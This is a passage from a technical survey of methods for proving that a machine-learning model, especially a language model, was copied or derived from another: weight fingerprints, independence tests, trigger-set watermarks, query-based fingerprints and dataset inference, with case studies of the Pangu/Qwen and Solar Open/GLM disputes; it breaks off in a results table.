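Tang and colleagues found that this score is high for almost any pair of models. When they replaced the signals with two unrelated sets of random numbers, the score was still 0.976. The diagonal of each table compares each question with itself, so its entries are always large. With thousands of coordinates and only 200 questions, the other entries are far smaller, and the diagonals make any two tables look alike. A standard correction reduced the score for random numbers to 0.001.

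Corrected scores for seven unrelated language models still ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. The same architectures with untrained weights averaged 0.46, so much of the similarity must come from training on similar text. In the largest comparison, the uncorrected measure classified all 98 related pairs correctly but none of the 672 unrelated pairs. The two weight-based methods in the test classified every unrelated pair correctly and missed 6% to 8% of the related pairs.

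REEF's score also depends on the inputs used to compare the models. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama2-7B with seven unrelated models and got scores of 0.19 to 0.24 with a public set of questions, but 0.59 to 0.68 with a set of film reviews. Tang and colleagues used the same set of questions on other models, and every unrelated pair scored above 0.5. A REEF score therefore means little unless the verifier also reports how unrelated models score on the same inputs. A dishonest claimant could also choose inputs that favour the claim.

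Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, look for groups of neurons that become active together, a technique they took from brain imaging:

1. Both models read the same ten text samples, and the verifier records the output of one layer for every token.
2. A statistical method called independent component analysis sorts each model's signals into 64 groups of neurons.
3. For each group, the verifier averages the activity of the main neurons at every token, which gives a curve that rises and falls through the text.
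4. The verifier calculates the rank correlation between every curve from one model and every curve from the other, averages it over the samples, and takes the highest of the 4,096 results as the score.

Liu and colleagues consider correlations above 0.5 to be strong. They tested the method on SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers deepened Mistral-7B from 32 to 48 layers and trained it further. Mistral-11B is another deepened version of Mistral-7B.

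| Models | Relation | FNF | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat and Llemma | Both trained from Llama2-7B | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B | Deepened copy | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B and Mistral-11B | Deepened copy | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and ChatGLM3-6B | Same architecture, partly different training data | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA3-8B | Independent | 0.38 | 0.79 |
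| Llama2-7B-chat and Amber | Independent, same architecture | 0.30 | 0.37 |

FNF identified SOLAR as a relative of Mistral-7B, but CKA did not. FNF scores also stayed above 0.99 after reordering, and between 0.50 and 0.97 after half a model's weights were removed. But the score for SOLAR and Mistral-7B is no higher than the score for ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3, which Liu and colleagues describe as differing only in parts of their training data. They count such models as one family, but a court would want to know whether one model contains the other's weights, and a score of 0.57 may not be enough to tell. Choosing the best of 4,096 correlations also raises the scores of independent models well above zero.

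Tang and colleagues' method, TrFP, records how strongly each layer changes the signal, how that change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the signal has moved since the start. All three are lengths, which reordering does not affect. TrFP classified all 770 pairs in their comparison correctly, with average scores of 0.89 for related models and 0.25 for unrelated ones.

### An exact test of independence

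SELF, REEF and FNF each compare a score with a threshold that the researchers chose by looking at a few dozen models. None gives the probability that an unrelated model would cross that threshold. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that does. It tests the hypothesis that the two models started from independently chosen random weights. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that hypothesis is true.

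The test makes use of reordering, the trick that defeats direct comparison. Before training, the random weights that went to the first hidden unit could just as well have gone to the second. Ordinary training treats all units by the same rule, so every reordered copy of the finished model was as likely to come out of training as the model itself. If the suspect model is independent, it should be no more similar to the owner's model than to the reordered copies. The simplest version has three steps:

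1. Measure the similarity of the two models, for instance by the distance between their weights.
2. Make *T* randomly reordered copies of the owner's model and measure the similarity of each copy to the suspect model.
3. Find where the original ranks among the copies. If it is more similar to the suspect than every copy is, the p-value is 1/(*T* + 1).

With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and a much smaller one would require far more copies. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by pairing every unit in each layer of one model with a unit in the other, so that the paired units' weights are as similar as possible overall. In a fine-tuned copy, each unit pairs with the unit of the same number, while between independent models the pairing is random. They then use a standard formula to compute a p-value for each layer from the rank correlation between the paired unit numbers, and another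 formula to combine the p-values of all the layers.

The researchers applied the test to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). The related models included Llemma, which had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. When the researchers compared Llama2-7B with four independent models, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.88. They also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The exact tests showed no sign of a relationship between these two models.

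An owner can rely on a low p-value without trusting the suspect, because its validity depends only on how the owner initialized and trained their own model. However, a thief can evade the test by fine-tuning the model and then shuffling its hidden units, which makes the pairing look random.

A second version of the test deals with this. In many language models, a hidden unit's value is the product of two numbers, which come from separate weight matrices called *gate* and *up*. A thief who moves a unit has to move its row in both matrices. The verifier pairs up the two models' units twice, once by their gate signals and once by their up signals. The two pairings match if one model is a shuffled copy of the other, and are unrelated if the models are independent.

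No theorem guarantees the second version's p-values, but on 141 independent pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and for every related pair they were close to zero. Zhu and colleagues then retrained blocks of one derived model from scratch at twice their original width, one block at a time, and still detected the relationship. Replacing all 32 blocks at once, as a thief might, would have been a harder test. The second version can also compare models layer by layer, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The same approach would suit a deepened model such as SOLAR.

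Under this hypothesis, a model distilled from the owner's outputs counts as independent because it has its own random start. The test will reject independence for two models that lawfully share a public ancestor. For example, the p-value for miqu-1-70b, the leaked Mistral model, was again too small to represent against Meta's Llama 2-70B, but was 0.571 against a later Llama model. Mistral had built the leaked model from Meta's weights. A verifier who finds shared ancestry still has to establish which model came first and what the licence allowed.

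### Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which splits some of its layers into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of deriving the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler measure than SELF. The paper calculates the standard deviation (the spread) of the weights in each of the four attention matrices in every layer, which gives four curves across the layers of each model. It then adjusts the curves to the same average and spread, and calculates the correlation between the two models' curves.

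The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs. Among the twelve models in the comparison, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. The paper also shows that the curves hardly changed when Alibaba turned an earlier Qwen model into a mixture of experts, the same kind of conversion the paper accuses Huawei of making.

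Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab said it had developed and trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend platform and had followed the usual standards when using other open-source code. In mentioning code, the lab was answering another part of the accusation. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but a company can lawfully reuse open-source code and still train its own weights.

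A correlation of 0.927 is unusual in this comparison, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The measure reduces each matrix of millions of weights to one number. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so the numbers form a smooth curve across layers, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance. Unrelated models score up to 0.7. The highest score for the Qwen family is almost as high as Pangu's, so similar training methods might explain much of the resemblance. Twelve models are also too few to show how often an independent model would reach 0.927.

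The measure is also easy to evade. A thief who doubles the query weights in one layer and halves the key weights there changes the shape of both curves without changing the model's outputs. The measure is therefore not robust to the kind of linear change that SELF deals with, although Yoon and colleagues describe it as robust to linear changes in the weights. A low score would not rule out theft, though a high score could still be evidence against a company that had made no attempt at disguise.

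HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists a report that a former employee had also accused Huawei of reusing parts of Qwen. A year later, *modelDNA* stated that no neutral party had been able to repeat the disputed calculations.

### Solar Open and GLM

The second dispute concerned Solar Open 100B, which the South Korean company Upstage developed for a government programme to build independent Korean models. Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source* reports the company's claim that it built the model "from scratch". On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the competing start-up Sionic AI, alleged that Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams in the programme, and the government was about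 to eliminate one of them.

Ko had compared the models' *LayerNorm* weights, the numbers γᵢ that multiply each coordinate before a layer uses it. According to KoreaTechDesk, the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was 96.8%. Upstage defended itself at a public verification meeting in Seoul, and it also had to explain some of its code. Digital Today reports that the company had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase, as the licence permits, and that it corrected the wording of its licence notice.

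Sionic AI later withdrew the technical argument. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains that LayerNorm weights typically start at 1 and stay mostly positive. When all the numbers in two lists are positive and similar in size, the lists have a high cosine similarity even if their patterns differ. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, although one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before computing the cosine similarity gives the *Pearson correlation*, which is −1 for these two lists.

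For comparison, the new analysis added Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently, and INTELLECT-3, which its makers openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air.

| Models | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |

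On Ko's original measure, the independent Microsoft model resembled GLM more closely than Solar Open did. Matching layers of Solar Open and GLM had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, barely higher than the 0.94 for mismatched layers. INTELLECT-3 kept its perfect correlation even though fine-tuning had changed up to 96% of the LayerNorm weights in its early layers, so an ordinary fine-tuned copy of GLM would probably have been easy to identify.

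The low correlation does not prove that Upstage trained its model independently, because a thief who reordered the coordinates of the whole model would also shuffle the LayerNorm weights and reduce their correlation with the original to about zero. Sionic AI points out that these weights make up less than 0.0002% of the model and recommends further tests with methods such as REEF. But based on Tang and colleagues' results, uncorrected REEF scores would probably have made Phi look suspicious as well.

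## Verifying a model that only answers queries

When a thief runs a stolen model as an online service, the verifier can only query it, and so cannot compare weights or check them for a watermark. The verifier has to find inputs to which a copy of the source model would respond differently from other models. The owner can use white-box access to the source model to choose those inputs.

### Trigger sets

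Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained image classifiers to give wrong answers to a few secret pictures. Attackers use the same technique, called a *backdoor*, to make a model misbehave on cue. The owner proceeds as follows:

1. Collect 100 abstract images that fit none of the model's classes, and draw a random label for each. One image in the study got the label "automobile".
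2. Publish a dated cryptographic *commitment* to the images and labels. This works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the contents until the owner opens it, and the owner cannot change them.
3. Train the model on its ordinary data, with two trigger images added to every batch of 100.
4. After a suspected theft, open the commitment, send the images to the suspect model and count how many answers match the labels.

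The marked classifiers learned all 100 labels and lost almost no accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the marked model scored 93.81% and an unmarked one 93.42%.

Adi and colleagues then assumed a thief with as much training data and time as the owner. Fine-tuning hardly affected triggers that the owner had included from the start of training. When the owner had added them to a finished model, a thief could remove many of them by resetting the output layer to random weights and retraining the whole network. A thief who adds a second set of triggers is also adding them to a finished model, and in the experiments this second set faded under further training while the owner's survived.

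The researchers also retrained the CIFAR-10 classifier on another photo collection, then restored its original output layer and tested it. It still gave 72 of the 100 secret labels. A verifier limited to queries cannot restore that layer, so a thief may escape the test by changing the list of classes that the service returns.

Once the owner has revealed the triggers, the thief can also train the model to forget them. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) therefore divides verification into steps, each with a new key. Adi and colleagues suggest the same approach, but a model can learn only a limited number of trigger sets before its accuracy drops. They outline a zero-knowledge proof that would convince a verifier without revealing the remaining triggers, but leave an efficient version to future work.

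### How many matches are enough

An unrelated model will match some of the trigger labels by chance. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) puts the expected number at |*T*|/|*L*|, the number of triggers divided by the number of classes, which is 10 for 100 triggers and 10 classes. Adi and colleagues' unmarked CIFAR-10 model matched 7.

The chance that an unrelated model matches at least *m* labels is

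*P*(*m*) = Σ C(100, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to 100,

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 100 triggers. This gives about 0.2% for 20 matches, 1.2 in a million for 27 and 0.35 in a million for 28. An owner who wants a false claim less than once in a million tests should therefore require 28 matches. A stolen model could forget 72 of the 100 triggers and still fail to pass as independent. With 100 classes, an unrelated model matches only one label on average, and 9 matches are enough for the same error rate.

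The calculation does not depend on how an unrelated model classifies abstract pictures. Even a model that classifies all of them as frogs has a one-in-ten chance of matching each randomly drawn label. But, as with a watermark in the weights, the owner must have drawn the labels before seeing the suspect model.

### Inputs near the decision boundary

An owner who published a model without triggers can use IPGuard, which leaves the model unchanged. A classifier computes a score *Z* for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Inputs for which the two highest scores are equal form the *decision boundary*. Cao and colleagues start with an image that the model gives label *i*, choose another label *j*, and adjust the pixels to minimize

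ReLU(*Z*ᵢ − *Z*ⱼ + *k*) + ReLU(max *Z*ₜ − *Z*ᵢ),

where the maximum covers all labels except *i* and *j*. The first term is zero when *j* beats *i* by at least *k*, and the second is zero when no third label beats *i*.

Suppose *k* is 2, the scores for cat, truck and dog are 5, 1 and 3, and the owner wants to move the image from cat to truck. The first term starts at 5 − 1 + 2 = 6 and the second at 0. If small changes to the pixels turn the scores into 4, 6 and 3, both terms are zero and the search stops. The image is now just on the truck side of the boundary. The owner needs the source model's weights to work out how to change the pixels, but the verifier needs only the suspect model's labels.

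Fine-tuning or pruning usually shifts the boundary only a little, so an image with some margin stays on the same side. Training from different random weights produces a different boundary, even with the same data and architecture. The owner has to choose a *k* large enough that minor changes to a stolen model don't alter its answers, but small enough that unrelated models don't give the same answers.

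Cao and colleagues made 100 such images for each of three classifiers and tested them on derived and independent models.

| Data set | Derived models | Lowest match | Independent models | Highest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 71% | 80 | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14 | 99% | 80 | 2% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 90% | 10 | 1% |

The 71% came from a model that had lost 7 of every 16 filters in the pruned layers. The derived models were all fine-tuned, retrained or pruned. Cao and colleagues did not test distillation, which they thought a thief might use to move the boundary.

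IPGuard did much worse in a later test. In *LiteGuard*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) disguised CIFAR-100 classifiers in six ways, including distillation and adding noise before fine-tuning. They measured the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. IPGuard's AUC was 0.708. LiteGuard, which trains each test input together with a small scoring function on examples of derived and independent models, reached 0.936.

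Some services return a probability for every class, which allows a more precise test. In *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Sano, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) let a third party choose an image, a class and a probability, such as 0.2. The owner alters the image almost invisibly so that the source model gives that class that probability. An exact copy returned nearly the requested value, while other models gave the class almost no probability. The only copies they tested were exact, and fine-tuning would probably disturb these precise values. A thief with the same weights could also pass the test, so it can prove that someone has the model but not that they trained it.

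### Secret questions for language models

A language model writes text rather than choosing from a short list of labels, and it may answer the same question differently each time because it picks its words partly at random. Owners have adapted trigger sets to language models by fine-tuning a model to give fixed answers to secret questions. Papers on this method call the question-and-answer pairs fingerprints, although the owner adds them to the model.

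*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab et al., 2025) compares two such schemes. Instructional Fingerprinting teaches the model to answer eight random strings with another random string, and one such answer is enough to identify a copy. An unrelated model would almost never produce that string, but anyone who reads the service's logs could spot the exchange. Scalable Fingerprinting uses up to 1,024 ordinary questions with unusual answers that are correct or sound plausible, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany. These exchanges look natural, but an unrelated model may give some of the same answers, so the verifier must require a minimum number of matches.

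Both depend on the model memorizing exact answers, which ordinary changes to the model can erase. Gloaguen and colleagues propose a mark that does not require word-for-word memorization.

### Marks spread over many answers

Their scheme adapts a watermark for generated text. Before each new token, the watermark uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a *green* list with a quarter of all tokens and a *red* list with the rest. It then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount δ, so the model picks green tokens more often than chance.

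A thief who ran the model would leave this step out, so Gloaguen and colleagues train the preference for green tokens into the weights. The owner keeps an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher, raises the green tokens' scores in the teacher's output, and trains the model to imitate those adjusted scores on text in one subject or language, in this case French. A second training term keeps the model's behaviour the same on other text.

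To test a suspect model, the verifier asks it 1,000 questions in French and counts the green tokens. If *N* of *L* tokens are green, the test statistic is

*z* = (*N* − 0.25*L*) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × *L*).

This measures how many standard deviations the count is above the expected number. One answer of 200 tokens with 54 green ones gives *z* = 0.65, which could easily be chance. With the same 27% share over 1,000 answers, 54,000 of 200,000 tokens are green and *z* is about 20.7, which is practically impossible by chance. The actual count is lower because the verifier leaves out repeated sequences.

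Gloaguen and colleagues ran each test five times on three language models. The table shows how often each mark identified Llama3.1-8B, the largest of the three.

| Change to the model or service | Instructional Fingerprinting | Scalable Fingerprinting | French mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction to advertise the company running the service | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
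| Removing half the weights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on general questions and answers (Alpaca) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Another model rewording the answers | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The French mark also survived fine-tuning on French conversations. A wrong verdict on an unmarked model never occurred in these tests.

But the mark does more harm than Gloaguen and colleagues reported. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, rebuilt the marked Llama3.1-8B and had it write stories in French. Its accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 0.64 to 0.61, but its *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, rose from 4.63 to 28.27. The average score that another language model gave the stories fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Gloaguen and colleagues missed this partly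 because their benchmarks mostly required short answers, and partly because the figure they called perplexity was a different quantity.

The damage came from setting δ to 4. Raising a green token's score by that much multiplies its odds against a red token by *e*⁴, or about 55, so the model often picks green words that barely fit. With δ = 2, the perplexity was still more than double the original model's, and with δ = 1, the mark was too weak to detect reliably after changes to the model.

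Hwang and colleagues instead raise the scores of green tokens only when they are already close to the highest score. The verifier uses the original model to find the places in an answer where two tokens were nearly tied, and counts green tokens only there. In several models, this produced better text at the same level of detectability, including after quantization, pruning and fine-tuning. The mark is too sparse to identify a single piece of text, but an owner can collect evidence from as many answers as the service will give.

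### What the thief gains by running the service

All these tests assume that the operator of the suspect service does not interfere with its answers, but a thief who runs the service can refuse suspicious inputs, reword answers or stop the model from giving a memorized reply. White-box access to the copy helps the thief do this because the thief can see the probability of each possible word.

Nasery and colleagues tested what such a thief could do against ten schemes. They assumed that the thief had no other model of equal quality, since otherwise there would be little reason to steal one. They found four general weaknesses:

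- **Exact answers.** Many tests look for one fixed reply. The thief can steer the model away from its most likely wording at the start of an answer, which often removes the secret reply but leaves most ordinary answers useful.
- **Overconfidence.** A model is unusually certain of answers it has memorized. The thief can therefore interfere only when the model is suspiciously sure. Training the answers in more weakly would hide them better, but ordinary fine-tuning would then erase them more easily.
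- **Strange questions.** Some schemes search for strings of tokens that make the source model give a particular answer. These strings look like gibberish, and a small language model can pick them out because it finds them very hard to predict.
- **Leaking patterns.** A statistical mark meant for one subject can show up in answers on others. About 35% of texts that the researchers generated from common English words carried a detectable mark, which let them work out part of the secret green lists and suppress those tokens.

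The table shows how many of the owner's queries failed after the attack and how much the attack reduced the average score on four benchmarks. Where the table gives two success rates, the lower one is for a verifier who accepts the secret answer anywhere in the reply.

| Scheme | How the owner identifies a copy | Queries that failed | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Memorized random answers | 100% | Under 5% |
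| Scalable Fingerprinting (Perinucleus) | Memorized unusual answers | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | Memorized longer answers | 100% | About 5% |
| Chain & Hash | Memorized random words | 95–100% | Under 6% |
| FPEdit | Short phrases edited into the weights | 90–100% | About 10% |
| EditMF | Invented facts edited into the weights | 94% | Almost none |
| ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint | Optimized strings of tokens | 100% | Almost none |
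| Domain watermark | Green tokens in answers on health care | 65% | 8% |

The study's abstract describes these attacks as completely bypassing all ten schemes, but its own results do not support that. EditMF, one of the ten, teaches a model the names of characters in novels that do not exist. With 16 invented facts, a 94% failure rate means that the model still answered about one query correctly, and an unrelated model would be very unlikely to guess such a name. On a Llama model, only about 70% of the queries failed.

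The domain watermark, an earlier version of Gloaguen and colleagues' French mark, survived the attack even better. Nasery and colleagues counted an answer as marked if an unmarked model would score that high less than 1% of the time. After the attack, 35 of every 100 answers still passed this test, compared with about one expected from an unmarked model. An owner who asked 100 questions would have overwhelming evidence, unless the thief discovered which subject was marked and blocked questions about it.

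The results for the other schemes are bad for owners. The attacks on Instructional Fingerprinting and on Scalable Fingerprinting, which Nasery helped design, left the service almost as useful as before. Nasery and colleagues recommend questions that look like ordinary traffic, answers that do not stand out in the model's probabilities, tests that do not rely on exact wording, and marks that reveal nothing about one another.

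### Newer tests and the attacks they leave open

The February 2026 version of Gloaguen and colleagues' paper includes attacks aimed at their mark. They reworded answers with a model trained to remove green-list watermarks, and they made the service reply to French questions in English. Both attacks weakened the mark in each answer, but 1,000 questions were still enough to detect it every time. Their main tests do not include the attack that learns the green lists. They also concede that a thief who knows the secret language could refuse all questions in it, though the thief would lose those customers. A thief might identify the language from the poor French stories that Hwang and colleagues found.

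Other methods do not add a mark to the model. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions so that the verifier does not have to compare free text. For each question, the owner picks an answer to which the source model assigns a low probability, then searches for extra text that makes the model choose it. The same text should make a copy, but not an unrelated model, switch to that answer.

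The owner keeps only questions with a large enough margin. If *q* is the probability of the chosen answer, its log-odds are log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The margin is the smaller of the log-odds with the extra text and the negative of the log-odds without it. If the extra text raises the probability from 5% to 95%, the margin is 2.94; if the probability rises only to 80%, the margin is 1.39. Making the margin as large as possible can be counterproductive, because very strong extra text also changes the answers of unrelated models.

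The method had an average AUC of 0.986 across four model families, with derived models that included fine-tuned and quantized copies. Three older methods scored between 0.79 and 0.91. But Wu and colleagues find the extra text with the same kind of search that produced the gibberish in Nasery and colleagues' study. They also assume that the service answers the verifier's questions, so a thief who filters out strange inputs might defeat the test.

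*AdaptPrint* (2026) makes filtering harder by not using a fixed list of questions. It builds new questions from the suspect model's answers, for instance by asking the model to continue a reply or respond to a follow-up.

In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) query the suspect model with ordinary problems in logic, programming and mathematics, which a service could hardly refuse to answer. The verifier gives the suspect's answers to the source model and records the probability it assigns to each token. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so the verifier repeats this with three unrelated public models. The verifier then uses a small neural network to condense the results and test whether the suspect is closer to the source model than to the others.

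The method, called TOPF, does not require the suspect model to repeat specific wording. It remained stable as the model's word choice became more random, while methods that compare texts became less accurate. The derived models in the main test included fine-tuned, merged and quantized copies, as well as copies with different instructions or reworded inputs.

| Source model | AUC | Derived models detected at a false-claim rate of 3% |
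|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.946 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.961 | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.987 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.822 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.985 | 87% |

HuRef, which compares weights directly, detected 89% to 92% of the same derived models, so TOPF comes close to a white-box test for most of the six. But an owner who used TOPF at this setting on 100 independent services would wrongly accuse about three of them. That error rate may be acceptable for deciding which services to investigate, but a TOPF match is far weaker evidence than 28 matches on a trigger set.

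A thief could also have another model reword every answer, so the source model would score that model's wording instead of the stolen model's. The TOPF tests covered reworded questions but not reworded answers. Nasery and colleagues exclude this attack when it requires a model as good as the stolen one. But rewording a solution is usually easier than finding it, so a less capable model might be enough.

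## Using training data the thief does not have

A model behaves slightly differently on the examples it learned from than on new ones, and a stolen copy inherits this behaviour. An owner can therefore test a suspect model with examples from their own training set. A positive result is evidence of copying only if nobody else trained on the same examples, so these tests assume that the thief has the weights but not the training data.

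### Why a thief might lack the data

The usual reason for assuming that a thief lacks the training data, also given in the paper on the watermarking scheme DNNShield, is that a thief who had the data could train a model instead of stealing one. This is plausible for small models. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Membership is Ownership*, trained an image generator with 30.5 million weights in about 34 hours, and a thief with the same data might not bother to steal it. But training a leading language model is very expensive, so even a thief who had all of the training data would save a lot of money by copying the weights. The data would also help the thief hide the theft, for instance by overwriting a watermark without losing much accuracy.

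A better reason is that the data and the finished model often end up in different places. A phone app, a model hub or a serving platform needs the weights but not the training data. This reason fails if the owner keeps both in the same cloud storage, or if malicious training code has hidden data in the weights.

A thief may have some of the training data. *VeriDIP* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the thief does not have the whole training set, but in its experiments the thief has a random 40% of it.

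| Thief's data | What the thief can do with it | Example from an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prune, quantize or reorder the weights, or distil the model with synthetic inputs | A thief trains an imitation on artificial images (Maini and colleagues) |
| Surrogate data | Fine-tune the copy, or distil it with realistic inputs | A thief uses 500,000 unlabelled photographs similar to CIFAR-10 (Maini and colleagues) |
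| Part of the training set | Fine-tune the copy on some of the original examples | A thief has 40% of the owner's data (Hu and colleagues) |
| The full training set | Train a new model, or rehearse the owner's test | A thief trains a different architecture on all the owner's images (Maini and colleagues) |

Surrogate data is easy to find for common tasks, so a useful test has to work against a thief who has it.

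### How dataset inference works

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on how classifiers learn. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training examples, so these usually lie a little further from it than fresh examples do. The difference is too small to say much about any one example, but it adds up over many. The test has four steps:

1. In the source model, the owner measures how far training examples and fresh examples lie from the decision boundary. Each example gets a list of 30 distances.
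2. The owner trains a small neural network to tell from these lists which examples were in the training set.
3. The verifier measures the same distances in the suspect model, using equal numbers of training and fresh examples, and the small network gives each example a score.
4. A t-test compares the average scores of the two groups. If the p-value is below a limit such as 0.01, the verifier concludes that the suspect model contains knowledge from the owner's data. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

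A verifier with white-box access to the suspect model can search for the smallest change to an image that produces each of the other labels. A verifier limited to queries can use Blind Walk, which adds increasing noise in a random direction until the label changes, then repeats this in other directions. Blind Walk needs only the model's predicted label and takes fewer than 30,000 queries for 100 examples.

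Surprisingly, Blind Walk usually gave clearer results than the white-box search. Maini and colleagues suggest that this is because, even for training images, a few tiny, carefully chosen changes can fool the model. The white-box search finds those changes, while Blind Walk's random steps measure the typical distance to the boundary.

### Why one example is not enough

Maini and colleagues explain the method with a simple classifier. Each input has a few informative numbers and *D* numbers that are pure noise with variance σ², and its label *y* is +1 or −1. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, and its answer is the sign of the total, *f*(*x*). The *margin* *y* × *f*(*x*) measures how firmly the model gives the right answer.

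The weights start at zero, and training passes once over *m* examples. For the noise, this produces the weights

*w* = *y*₁*n*₁ + *y*₂*n*₂ + … + *y*ₘ*n*ₘ,

where *n*ᵢ is the noise in example *i*. If the model sees the first example again, its margin includes the product of *n*₁ with itself, which is a sum of *D* squares and averages *D*σ². A fresh example has no matching term in *w*, so its noise adds zero on average. The first theorem follows: the average margin is larger by *D*σ² for training examples than for fresh ones.

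In the paper's example, *m* is 50,000 and *D* is 900, so the difference between the averages is 900σ². But all the other training examples add noise to each margin, with a standard deviation of √(*mD*) × σ², or about 6,700σ², which is more than seven times the difference.

The second theorem concerns *membership inference*, which means guessing whether a given example was in the training set. It gives the chance of a correct guess as Φ(√(*D*/2*m*)), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For the example, this is Φ(0.095), or about 0.54. The paper prints 0.526, which does not follow from its formula. The formula actually gives the chance that a random training example has a larger margin than a random fresh one. Someone who judges one example at a time does best with a cut-off halfway between the two average margins, which gives a correct guess with probability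 Φ(½√(*D*/*m*)), or 0.527. On either calculation, membership inference is barely better than random guessing.

In the third theorem, the owner averages the margins of all 50,000 training examples and compares the result with the average for 50,000 fresh examples. Averaging reduces the standard deviation to √(2*D*) × σ², or about 42σ², while the expected difference stays at 900σ². With a cut-off at 450σ², the chance of a wrong verdict is Φ(−10.6), or about 10⁻²⁶.

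An owner will rarely want to reveal the whole training set, however. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, calculated the chance of a false claim when the owner reveals only *k* examples:

*P* = 1 − Φ(√(*kD*) / (2√(2*m*))).

For the same 50,000 examples and 900 noise dimensions, the formula gives these results:

| Training examples revealed | Chance of a false claim |
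|---|---|
| 10 | 44% |
| 50 | 37% |
| 500 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 0.04% |
| 50,000 | About 10⁻²⁶ |

So the theorem does not support a claim based on 50 examples. Szyller and colleagues also show that this much noise can make the model nearly useless. They calculate that if the informative part of the input is weak, accuracy is at most 62% with 1,000 noise dimensions. With 10 dimensions, accuracy can reach 99.9%, but the owner would make a false claim 31% of the time even after revealing 10,000 examples.

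### Results on image classifiers

Real neural networks memorize more than this simple model, and dataset inference worked much better on them. The table gives approximate p-values from Blind Walk when the owner revealed only 10 training examples. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Suspect model | What the thief had | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | Weights | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
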